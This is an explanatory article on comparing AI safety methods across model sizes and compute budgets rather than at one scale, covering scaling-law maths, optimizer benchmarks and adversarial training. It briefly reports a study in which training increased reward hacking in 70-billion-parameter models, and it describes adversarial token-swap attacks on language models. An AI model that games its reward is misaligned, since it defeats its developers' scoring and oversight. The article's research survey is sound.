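# Comparing AI safety methods along scaling curves instead of at a single compute budget

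## What a scaling curve is and what a test at one model size leaves out

A scaling curve plots how well a machine-learning method performs against the size of the model, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used. Researchers first drew such curves to predict how much better a language model would become if they made it larger. They can also use the curves to compare two methods. Some researchers now argue that anyone who proposes a way of making language models safer should plot curves for both the new method and the older one it competes with over a range of scales, instead of testing the two on a single model.

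Safety methods are usually tested at only one model size. For example, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) introduces POET, a modification of a standard method of safety training. The experimenters applied each method to a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Mistral, gave the resulting models 500 harmful instructions, and had another model judge the answers. The harmful response rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, as scored by a judge) was 54.8% with the standard method and 17.9% with POET, a reduction of about two thirds. This result alone doesn't show how much POET would reduce the rate in a model a hundred times larger.

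We can infer little from this result about a model with 700 billion parameters, and the effect already varies between much smaller models. On Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the same modification lowered the rate from 21.7% to 12.7%. The gap, meaning the difference in outcome between two methods at the same scale, was 9 percentage points on this model and 36.9 on the 7-billion-parameter model. The two models are almost equal in size but differ in much else, so these two numbers don't establish a trend with scale. The results are compatible with the gap vanishing at 700 billion parameters, widening, or reversing so that POET becomes the worse choice.

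The standard method in this example is the baseline, the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. Testing both methods at one model size and one training budget is a single-point comparison.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It learns from tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software splits a text. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training consumes, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the estimate that most later work uses. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter and token,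 so that for N parameters and D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. If a safety method then trains the model on another 10 million tokens, the formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 200,000 times fewer.

Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, a number that expresses how badly a model predicts the next token. They found that it falls with size as L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N₀ is a constant. The number 0.076 is the exponent, and it sets how fast the outcome changes with scale: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line. Many later studies add a constant, and write

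L(C) = E + aC^(−b),

where b is again the exponent and E is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.

Safety research mostly plots something other than loss on the vertical axis, such as the harmful response rate. That rate must lie between 0 and 100%, and Canale (2026) points out in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that a bounded count of successes cannot follow a power law once it nears its limit. Here, a scaling curve is any set of measurements of the same outcome at several scales, whether or not they fit a formula.

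Most of the evidence concerns a few kinds of safety method. In adversarial training, developers attack the model with inputs altered to make it fail, train it on those inputs, and then attack it again. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request and trains the model to favour the preferred one. Its standard form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback usually first trains a separate model to score answers. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it can also lead the model to refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. These categories overlap because the preferred answer in a DPO pair can itself be a refusal, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains.

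### Three budgets that can grow

"At larger scale" can mean that the model has more parameters, that the developer has a larger training budget, or that the attacker has a larger budget. Comparing methods at a single point holds all three fixed.

A larger model does not always take more compute to train. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while its successor Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the two took about the same compute, roughly 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that Chinchilla nevertheless did better across a wide range of tests. Canale accordingly calls parameter count alone an ambiguous axis. The same ambiguity affects safety studies that use existing model families. Researchers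 like the Pythia family because its models share one training recipe. They range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and each saw about 300 billion tokens. Along a curve over Pythia's sizes, the number of tokens per parameter therefore changes too, from some 21,000 for the smallest model to 25 for the largest.

The training budget also includes the resources used for the safety method itself, such as preference pairs or rounds of adversarial training. Two methods that use the same number of examples can differ a good deal in compute, since adversarial training needs compute for the attacks as well as for the training. Whether a comparison is fair at a given point depends on which of these quantities the experimenter equalized.

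The attacker's budget is specific to safety and security. One attack in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) appends ten tokens to a prompt and then swaps them, one at a time, for tokens that push the model closer to a mistake. More rounds of swapping use more compute and produce more mistakes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs the model handled correctly before the attack that it fails on afterward. Excluding inputs the model already got wrong keeps incompetence from counting as vulnerability. Howe and colleagues varied model size, adversarial-training compute and attack compute separately, and found that size alone does not reliably make a model more robust.

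Confusing these axes leads to bad inferences. Several studies have found regular laws for how attack success rises with the number of attempts. Canale notes that these laws describe attack effort, not model size. A defender can use them to predict how well a more persistent attacker will do against the same model, but not how well attacks will work against the next, larger model.

### How comparison by curves arose

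Kaplan and colleagues varied model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and already used their curves to compare methods as well as to make forecasts. They trained both LSTMs, an older kind of network, and the now-standard Transformers, and plotted the performance of each against model size. The LSTMs matched the Transformers on tokens near the beginning of a text but did worse on later ones.

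Kaplan and colleagues' best-known advice, since superseded, was that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which the steps of training shrink over time) for all their models, whatever the length of the run. Shorter runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of their own, so training on less data seemed less effective than it was. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Measurements at many scales can therefore still mislead if a setting suits some scales better than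 others.

The approach is almost as old in safety research. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared two ways of teaching a model what people want: imitating good examples and learning to tell better answers from worse. One of their graphs plots the gap between the two methods against model size, which is very nearly what advocates of multi-scale comparison now ask for.

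The explicit complaint about single-point comparisons came from people who design architectures, the layouts of neural networks. *Scale Efficiently* (2021) found that the same design change had very different effects at different compute levels, and warned that improvements found at small scale might not carry over to larger scales. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, the largest with about 40 billion parameters. They objected to the habit of presenting new architectures at only one or a few sizes, and found that the best architecture can change with scale. Their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, show this for the standard Transformer and the Evolved Transformer, a variant produced by automated search.

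| Size class | Parameters (standard / Evolved) | Standard Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16M / 19M | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 60M / 79M | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 223M / 218M | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 738M / 1.0B | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9B / 2.2B | 81.5 | 78.3 |

A paper that stopped at the second row would have recommended the Evolved Transformer. The reversal is uncertain, though, because the early lead is under one point, the Evolved models in the first two rows have more parameters, and the variant was already behind on the related GLUE tasks at the small size. There is stronger evidence that a near tie at small scale became a clear deficit at larger scale.

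Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, used the name "scaling law crossover" for cases where two scaling curves meet and the ranking of the methods reverses beyond that scale. In Xiao's simplest case, one rule keeps the learning rate constant and another lowers it as the network gets wider. The two perform almost the same up to a width of 1,024, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead, but beyond that width lowering the rate wins by a growing margin. In the hardest case, a package of three changes, including gradient normalization, improved small models but made large ones worse. The crossover came at 2 to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and Xiao could not explain it.

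Howe and colleagues applied the argument to safety. They wrote that experiments with fixed compute on a handful of model sizes support only limited conclusions, because a stronger attack, a defence that uses more compute or a larger model could drastically change the attack success rate. So even if a model withstands today's best attacks, its successors may not. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring directly whether a gap narrows or widens with compute. They mainly measured gaps between kinds of test text, such as regional varieties of English, but the same calculation works for the gap between two methods.

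*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public platform that requires contributors to compare a proposed architecture with its baseline at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, before a longer test on a model with 1 billion parameters.

### A weak and a strong form of the claim

Safety papers vary in the range of model sizes they test. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat the best competing method by 5.51 points on a safety benchmark with Qwen2-7B, and the other two models in its tests also have 7 billion parameters. The experiments in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) stop at 8 billion parameters, and all of them ran on a single workstation with four graphics processors. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) covers five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters,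 and its method has the lowest average safety error at every size. Canale surveyed how safety findings change with scale and found that most comparisons involve two to five sizes and that many studies stop at 70 billion parameters.

The weak form of the claim is that anyone comparing two safety methods should report results for both at more than one scale. To justify this, we only need to show that the gap between methods changes with scale often enough, and by enough, for readers to want to know. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, the proposed method's lead over standard DPO widens between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A test at only one of those sizes would have ranked the methods correctly but given a misleading estimate of the benefit.

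The strong form of the claim is that rankings from single-point comparisons are generally untrustworthy. This requires many crossovers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports something close to one. The experimenters trained models with deliberately implanted faults to be more consistent with their own outputs. In models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, it did so in none of them, and reward hacking increased. But there were only ten runs per fault at the larger size, and the same training reduced another fault in all ten runs there, compared with 61% of runs at the smaller sizes.

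The same result can support the weak form and count against the strong one, as when a method keeps its lead at five model sizes while the margin triples. Meeting the weak demand also doesn't settle which method is better at the scale that matters, because the ranking may reverse above the largest model anyone has tested. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, finds no consensus on how far beyond the measured range a fitted curve remains accurate.

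The strong form of the claim depends on how often the method that wins at small scale loses at large scale, among all the pairs of methods that researchers compare. We can't estimate that frequency from a collection of crossovers, because researchers can publish a reversal but usually not an unchanged ranking.

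## How the gap between two methods shrinks, grows or reverses with compute

Suppose that the harmful response rate h falls as a developer spends more compute C, and that it follows the same formula as loss:

h(C) = h∞ + aC^(−b).

Here C is compute, measured in multiples of a small experiment's budget, so C = 1 is the small experiment and C = 1,000 is a run a thousand times larger. The term h∞ is the asymptote, b is the exponent, and a is the amount of harm at C = 1 that more compute can remove.

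### Where two curves meet

Take a baseline with constants a₁ and b₁ and a new method with constants a₂ and b₂, and let both asymptotes be zero. The curves meet where a₁C^(−b₁) = a₂C^(−b₂). Multiplying both sides by C^(b₂) and dividing by a₁ gives C^(b₂−b₁) = a₂/a₁, so the crossover lies at

C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂−b₁)).

Suppose the harmful response rate is 30·C^(−0.1) percent for the baseline and 45·C^(−0.2) percent for the new method, where C is compute. The two rates are equal at C* = 1.5^10, or about 58.

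| Compute C | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| 58 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 11.3% |

At C = 1, the new method trails the baseline by 15 points, so someone who compared them only at that budget would reject it. Adding a run at C = 10 would show that the gap is closing, although the baseline still leads there.

The difference between the exponents is in the denominator of the formula, so small errors in that difference move the crossover a lot. If the new method's exponent were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the curves would meet at about C = 159. They would meet at about C = 3,300 if it were 0.15, and never if the two exponents were equal.

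Asymptotes can make two curves cross twice or not at all. Suppose the new method still starts at 45%, but more compute can't remove 5 points of that, so its rate is 5 + 40·C^(−0.2). It now overtakes the baseline only at C = 1,024, where both are at 15%, and falls behind again at about C = 1,050,000, where both are at 7.5%. If the asymptote is 6% instead of 5%, the curves never meet and the baseline is better at every budget. An experimenter with a budget of C = 100 could hardly tell these two cases apart. The new method's rate would be 20.9% with the 5% asymptote and 21.5% with the 6% one, while a test with 500 harmful requests has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The method with the lower asymptote always wins eventually, but that may take far more compute than anyone has.

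### Three measures of the same gap

Whether a gap shrinks can depend on how we express it. Suppose a baseline has a harmful response rate of 40% and a new method has a rate of 20%, and with more compute these fall to 4% and 2%. The absolute gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the baseline's rate is still twice the new method's.

The compute multiplier, a third measure, is how many times more compute the baseline needs to match the new method. If both rates fall as C^(−0.1) and the baseline's rate is twice the new method's, the multiplier is 2^10 = 1,024 at every point on the curves. In general, when both rates fall toward zero as C^(−b), a ratio of r between them corresponds to a multiplier of r^(1/b). With an exponent of 0.5, the same twofold ratio gives a multiplier of only 4.

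When the exponents differ, the multiplier changes with scale. In the earlier example it equals C/58, so at C = 1,000 the baseline would need about 17 times as much compute to match the new method, although the rates differ by less than 4 points. If the baseline's asymptote is above the rate the new method has already reached, no multiplier exists, because no amount of compute will bring the baseline down to that rate.

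When a scaling curve is flat, a small change in loss produces a large change in the compute multiplier. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the exponent for language-model loss may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in estimated compute, so slight mistuning can make a method look much less efficient than it is.

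Which of the three measures to use depends on the purpose. Someone who deploys a model and expects a million harmful requests should care about the absolute gap, which determines how many harmful answers are avoided. A developer choosing between a better method and a larger budget needs the multiplier. Anyone who reports a shrinking gap should at least say which measure shrank.

Rates near 0 or 100% leave little room for a difference between methods, so the gap in percentage points can change with scale even when a method's effect on the odds stays the same. For example, if a safety method always divides the odds of a harmful answer (harmful answers per harmless one) by four, it lowers a baseline rate of 98% to 92.5%, a gap of 5.5 points. It lowers 50% to 20%, a gap of 30 points, and 2% to 0.5%, a gap of 1.5 points. If the baseline improves from 98% to 50% as the models grow, the measured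 benefit would increase more than fivefold. If the baseline improves from 50% to 2%, the measured benefit would nearly vanish.

Small samples can also hide a gap. If the true rates of harmful answers are 0.1% and 0.02%, a test with 500 requests will more likely than not find none from either model, and a fivefold difference will look like a tie. Small samples can exaggerate a ratio too, since chance easily produces three harmful answers from one model and one from the other. Ratios depend on whether we count safe or harmful answers. Two models that give 98% and 99% safe answers look almost the same, but their harmful rates, 2% and 1%, differ by a factor of two. A multi-scale test therefore needs requests or attacks hard enough to keep both methods' rates away from 0% and 100% at every size.

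### Curves that level off

A formula with a finite ceiling suits outcomes that climb and then saturate, as they often do in reinforcement learning. There the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers of the kind that scored well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described such training with the curve

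R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed, and R₀ is its starting value. A is the asymptote. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, because the denominator equals 2 there. B sets how steeply the curve rises around Cmid. When C is much larger than Cmid, the formula reduces to A − D·C^(−B), with D = (A − R₀)·Cmid^B, a power law that approaches A from below.

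Two such curves can easily cross. For example, two methods might both have R₀ = 0 and B = 1, with A = 0.5 and Cmid = 1 for the fast method and A = 0.7 and Cmid = 4 for the slow one. Their pass rates are then 0.5C/(C + 1) and 0.7C/(C + 4), which are equal at C = 6.5. The fast method leads by 0.25 to 0.14 at C = 1 but trails by 0.50 to 0.67 at C = 100.

Khatri and colleagues tested which design choices change the asymptote and which change only how fast training approaches it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and every 100 training steps the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. They first varied one choice at a time in short runs. Then they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time in runs about four times as long. They fitted the curve to the first half of each longer run, and it closely predicted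 the second half. In a much larger run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fit to the first half gave an asymptote of 0.645, and the measured curve levelled off near 0.65.

Two kinds of choice clearly moved the asymptote in the short runs. One was the loss type, the formula that turns scores into changes to the model. Replacing DAPO, a popular loss type, with either GSPO or CISPO raised the asymptote considerably. The other was numerical precision. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same words, and doing the last layer's arithmetic with 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch. This change alone raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. The way of normalizing scores and the penalty for long answers mainly changed efficiency rather than the asymptote.

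Khatri and colleagues also observed real crossovers. Larger batches (more answers per update of the model) and longer permitted answers both slowed early progress and paid off later, as the fitted constants reflect:

| Setting | Cmid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 768, answers of up to 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

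The difference in A is 0.035. Across three repetitions of the same run, the asymptote varied by up to ±0.015, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error, so the reversals are probably real but not large.

The division between choices that raise the asymptote and choices that save compute is less firm than the short runs suggest. Putting DAPO back into the finished recipe, or removing the precision fix, left the asymptote within the margin of error and reduced only efficiency. The precision fix did help again when the recipe was applied to a larger model. So the same choice can shift the asymptote in one recipe and hardly matter in another. DAPO's asymptote also depends on its clipping threshold, which limits how strongly a single answer can influence the model, so a badly tuned baseline could appear to have an inherently lower asymptote. Most of these experiments hold the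 model fixed and vary only training compute, so they provide little evidence about whether two methods would change places between a small model and a large one.

If the data stop before the curve visibly bends, the fitted asymptote depends heavily on the choice of formula, and so does any crossover calculated from it. In an independent test, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both the saturating curve and a straight line in log C to two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. The two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable within the fitted range. When training continued to almost twice the compute, one run followed the straight line more closely and the other levelled off.

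### Optimizers and the shrinking speedup

Research on optimizers offers the clearest measured case of a shrinking gap, along with an instructive dispute about one. An optimizer is the rule that training uses to turn errors into parameter changes. The usual baseline is AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Newer optimizers such as Muon, Soap and Kron treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole matrix at once. Their inventors and others claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW.

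Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers against AdamW on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, though they tested only a few at the largest size. They varied the training data from one to eight times the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. They measured speedup as a compute multiplier, which is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's loss divided by the number the other optimizer used. To estimate how many tokens AdamW would need, they fitted a power law with an asymptote to its loss at each model size. The multiplier leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which earlier work had put at under 10% with a good implementation.

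The best speedup over a well-tuned AdamW was 1.4x, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters it was about 1.1x, and the faster optimizers no longer improved scores on question-answering and reasoning tasks. After the longest training at that size, AdamW averaged 67.15 on these tasks and Muon averaged 66.98.

A good part of the fall in speedup from 2 to 1.1 comes from fairer tuning of AdamW rather than from scale. Many earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. That gain is as large as most of the claimed improvements. For a claimed speedup of 2, fair tuning accounts for the drop to 1.4 and scale for the drop from 1.4 to 1.1, or about 60% and 40% of the fall in logarithmic terms. This split is rough because the original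 claims also came from different data and batch sizes. Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4, so little remained for tuning to correct.

The direction of change also depends on which budget grows. In these experiments the speedup of the matrix-based optimizers fell with model size but rose with the amount of data. The order among them changed too. These are the final losses of models with 130 million parameters (lower is better), where NAdamW is a close relative of AdamW:

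| Training tokens | Muon | Kron | NAdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 3.464 | 3.492 | 3.531 |
| 5 billion | 3.369 | 3.389 | 3.394 |
| 10 billion | 3.296 | 3.307 | 3.319 |
| 21 billion | 3.240 | 3.239 | 3.251 |

Muon's lead over Kron shrinks at every step, and in the last row Kron is ahead by 0.001. During tuning, Wen and colleagues adopted a new setting only if it improved the loss by at least 0.003, so the last row is best read as a tie. When the data is doubled again, both Soap and NAdamW beat Muon at this size.

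Every number in the table comes from a completed run. Wen and colleagues warn against comparing optimizers partway through training, because the learning rate usually falls toward the end and the loss curves can cross several times as it falls. Khatri and colleagues could get a scaling curve from a single run partly because they kept the learning rate constant.

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) independently benchmarked optimizers on models of up to 720 million parameters. On their smallest models, many optimizers beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap with Soap and a version of Muon as training went on. This can be consistent with the finding that the speedup rises with data, because Semenov and colleagues compared losses instead of speedups. As the loss curves flatten, a smaller difference in loss can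 take more tokens to close, so the loss gap may shrink while the compute multiplier grows. Several optimizers also did much better in the benchmark with larger batches. Wen and colleagues used larger batches throughout, and they suspect that this explains much of the disagreement over Muon's rank.

### Is the shrinkage a property of the method?

Settings that suit only some scales, like Kaplan and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, can also make a gap shrink, because the new method may become worse tuned as the models grow. Qiu and colleagues argue that this happened to the matrix-based optimizers. They worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with the network's width and depth, and reduced weight decay, the slight shrinking of all weights at every step, in proportion to width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 from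 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they left the settings unchanged, and Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 when they scaled its settings by a rule that works well for AdamW.

That is close to the figure Wen and colleagues reported at a similar size. They fitted a formula for how the best settings change with size and data instead of simply reusing small-model settings. They checked the formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, where its prediction came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they describe this check only for AdamW. It supports the tuning of the AdamW baseline at the largest size but leaves open whether Muon was tuned equally well. Qiu and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they doubled and halved their settings on the larger models for all four optimizers and found no improvement.

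In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), who include some of the original team, replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix and of each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, plain Muon again gained only about 10% over AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball gained 20 to 30%, and this gain increased with longer training. Muon's advantage did shrink in its commonly used form, but changing one component removed much of the shrinkage.

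Fair tuning can also uncover a growing gap. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a claim that Muon improves if its weight decay varies during training. Tuning the constant-decay version just as carefully removed about 90% of the reported gain at small scale. The remaining advantage grew with model size, from about 10% to 21% of the untuned gap as active parameters increased eightfold. Someone who tuned only the smallest model might therefore have dismissed the benefit.

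Safety researchers need to tune both methods at every scale they plot. If they tune a new preference-optimization method on a model with 7 billion parameters and compare it with DPO at default settings, any advantage could come more from the settings than from the methods. Repeating that comparison at five model sizes would produce a curve, but the comparison would still be unfair to DPO.

### What happens at larger sizes

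Wen and colleagues also fitted loss curves for AdamW and Muon with separate terms for model size and data. Extended to 7 billion parameters, the curves predict a slightly higher loss for Muon. Muon's fitted asymptote is 1.806 and AdamW's is 1.732, so the formulas imply that AdamW must eventually win. But the predicted difference at 7 billion parameters is only about 0.002, smaller than the typical errors of the two fits (0.003 and 0.005), so the forecast of a crossover at that size is too uncertain to rely on.

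Later experiments at such sizes have not produced it. In the Hyperball study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than one trained with AdamW. This does not directly test the forecast, because both runs used hand-chosen settings and the better one combined Muon with Hyperball. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers a wider range, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, though with models that generate images or video by gradually removing noise. Muon had the lower loss at all four sizes and improved the best score on a measure of visual quality by 12.9 to 19.1%. Qiu and colleagues mention that Muon has also trained language models with a trillion parameters, but measuring the gap at that size requires a matching AdamW run.

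More data does not necessarily reverse the ranking either. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) trained a small non-Transformer model on 19 times the recommended amount of data. Muon's advantage in loss kept narrowing but was still 0.017 at the end. This is a single example, with one model size and one random seed.

Which method leads can depend on whether the horizontal axis shows training steps, data or training time. In the diffusion experiments, Muon led at equal numbers of training steps, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports a similar split on small models. Muon won every comparison at equal data, but at equal training time it led only on image models, while AdamW led on language models. The Muon optimizer itself took up over half of the training time, so a faster implementation could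 change the result. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage in language-model training increases with batch size, which developers often raise to spread a large run over more processors.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared models after fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on a particular task. Models pretrained with Muon stayed ahead when there was little pretraining data, but those pretrained with AdamW overtook them beyond a certain amount. In larger models, this happened at fewer tokens per parameter. Safety training also usually comes after pretraining, so a method's lead at the end of one stage may not last through the next, and the point where it disappears can vary with model size.

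## Adversarial training across model sizes and compute budgets

Researchers first drew scaling curves for adversarial training on image classifiers and later on language models, where the curves span a 1,500-fold range of model sizes. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has altered each example in the most damaging way the rules allow:

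min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss. The alteration is δ, S is the set of permitted alterations, and E is the average over the training examples. For images, S usually contains every alteration that changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker solves the inner problem (max), and the developer solves the outer one (min).

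Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack that improves δ in small steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model. Developers have to repeat the attack throughout training, because an alteration that makes the model fail now may be harmless after the next parameter update.

Image researchers usually attack every batch of training images afresh. Text is harder to attack because a token can't change by a tiny amount, and Howe and colleagues therefore worked in rounds:

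1. They attacked the current model on 200 examples from the training set.
2. They added the altered examples to a pool.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest unaltered.
4. They saved a copy of the model for later tests and went back to the attack.

The pool supplied at most 80% of the examples in a round. After round 4, the examples drawn from it were mainly recent alterations and those that still produced a high loss, so training concentrated on the model's current failures. The attack also increased from 8 to 64 iterations during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped finding mistakes.

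### Image classifiers

The standard test for image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a standard set of four attacks. The best result rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and the best models were often very large and came from industrial laboratories.

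Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer compute could drive this progress. They trained 320 models with 36 to 266 million parameters and varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the amount of data. Then they divided the range of training compute into 19 bands, took the most robust model in each band, and fitted

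robust accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01,

with an R² of 0.76. The constant depends on the unit of compute, so the exponent is the informative part. Ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.02, which would take a model from 55% to a little over 56%. Since they give the exponent to only two decimals, the true gain from ten times the compute could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5%.

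This curve describes one set of recipes and is a poor guide to what adversarial training can achieve. The best of the 320 models reached 60.14%. At an exponent of 0.01, reaching 71% would take more than ten million times as much compute, but another team had already reported 71%.

In the same experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues compared the original adversarial loss, which uses only the altered images, with a popular alternative called TRADES. TRADES sums the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and a penalty for the largest change in the model's output that an attack can cause. They also tested weight averaging, which uses a running average of the parameters during training as the final model. These choices made a large difference to robust accuracy when they trained on the real CIFAR-10 images alone, but mattered much less when they added a million generated images, while model size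 mattered more.

Anyone who proposed a new loss based only on results with the real images would therefore report a gap that largely disappears with more data. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Debenedetti and colleagues inferred it from the spread of results and from a statistical model that ranked the settings by how well they predicted accuracy, and they didn't repeat their runs to obtain confidence intervals. They also failed to reproduce another team's published result, getting 59.92% with a recipe that was reported to reach 63.58%. This unexplained difference of 3.7 points is as large as many of the improvements reported in this field.

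Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached a more useful set of curves by varying model size and data separately. They trained models of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They fitted the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for language models,

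L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and E the asymptote, and they let B and E depend on the quality of the images. According to the fitted curves, the model that then held the record among networks of this type was too large for the amount of data it had seen. They tested this by training a model with 79 million parameters on the same compute budget as the record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller model reached 71.59% and the record holder 70.69%.

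They could match the earlier record with 20% less compute. With a larger budget of over 10²¹ operations, they raised the record to 73.71%. Part of the method's apparent limit came from dividing the budget poorly between parameters and data. The best division also depends on the quality of the generated images. With the worst images, the ideal model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the ideal amount of data as the 0.27 power. With good ones, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so a rule tuned on one data source would misallocate the budget on another.

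The curves predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the scale of the record run. A forecast over nine orders of magnitude is weak evidence on its own, but Bartoldson and colleagues found an independent reason to expect a ceiling near that level. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best model had got wrong. Assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The attack had changed some images so much that they no longer showed the object on the label. When the team removed 727 such images from the test, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The human estimate comes from only three people, though, and the images they classified had been altered to fool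 this particular model.

CIFAR-10 remains unsolved in this sense. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models under the same attack rules, and they reach 27 to 64% robust accuracy, below the 2024 record. Adversarial training also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images, which is between 82 and 94%.

Scale appears to help more under milder tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that errors across a range of image models fall by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The study's image alterations include random noise, masks and common kinds of corruption. An attacker who searches for the worst case can do much more damage.

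### Model size without adversarial training

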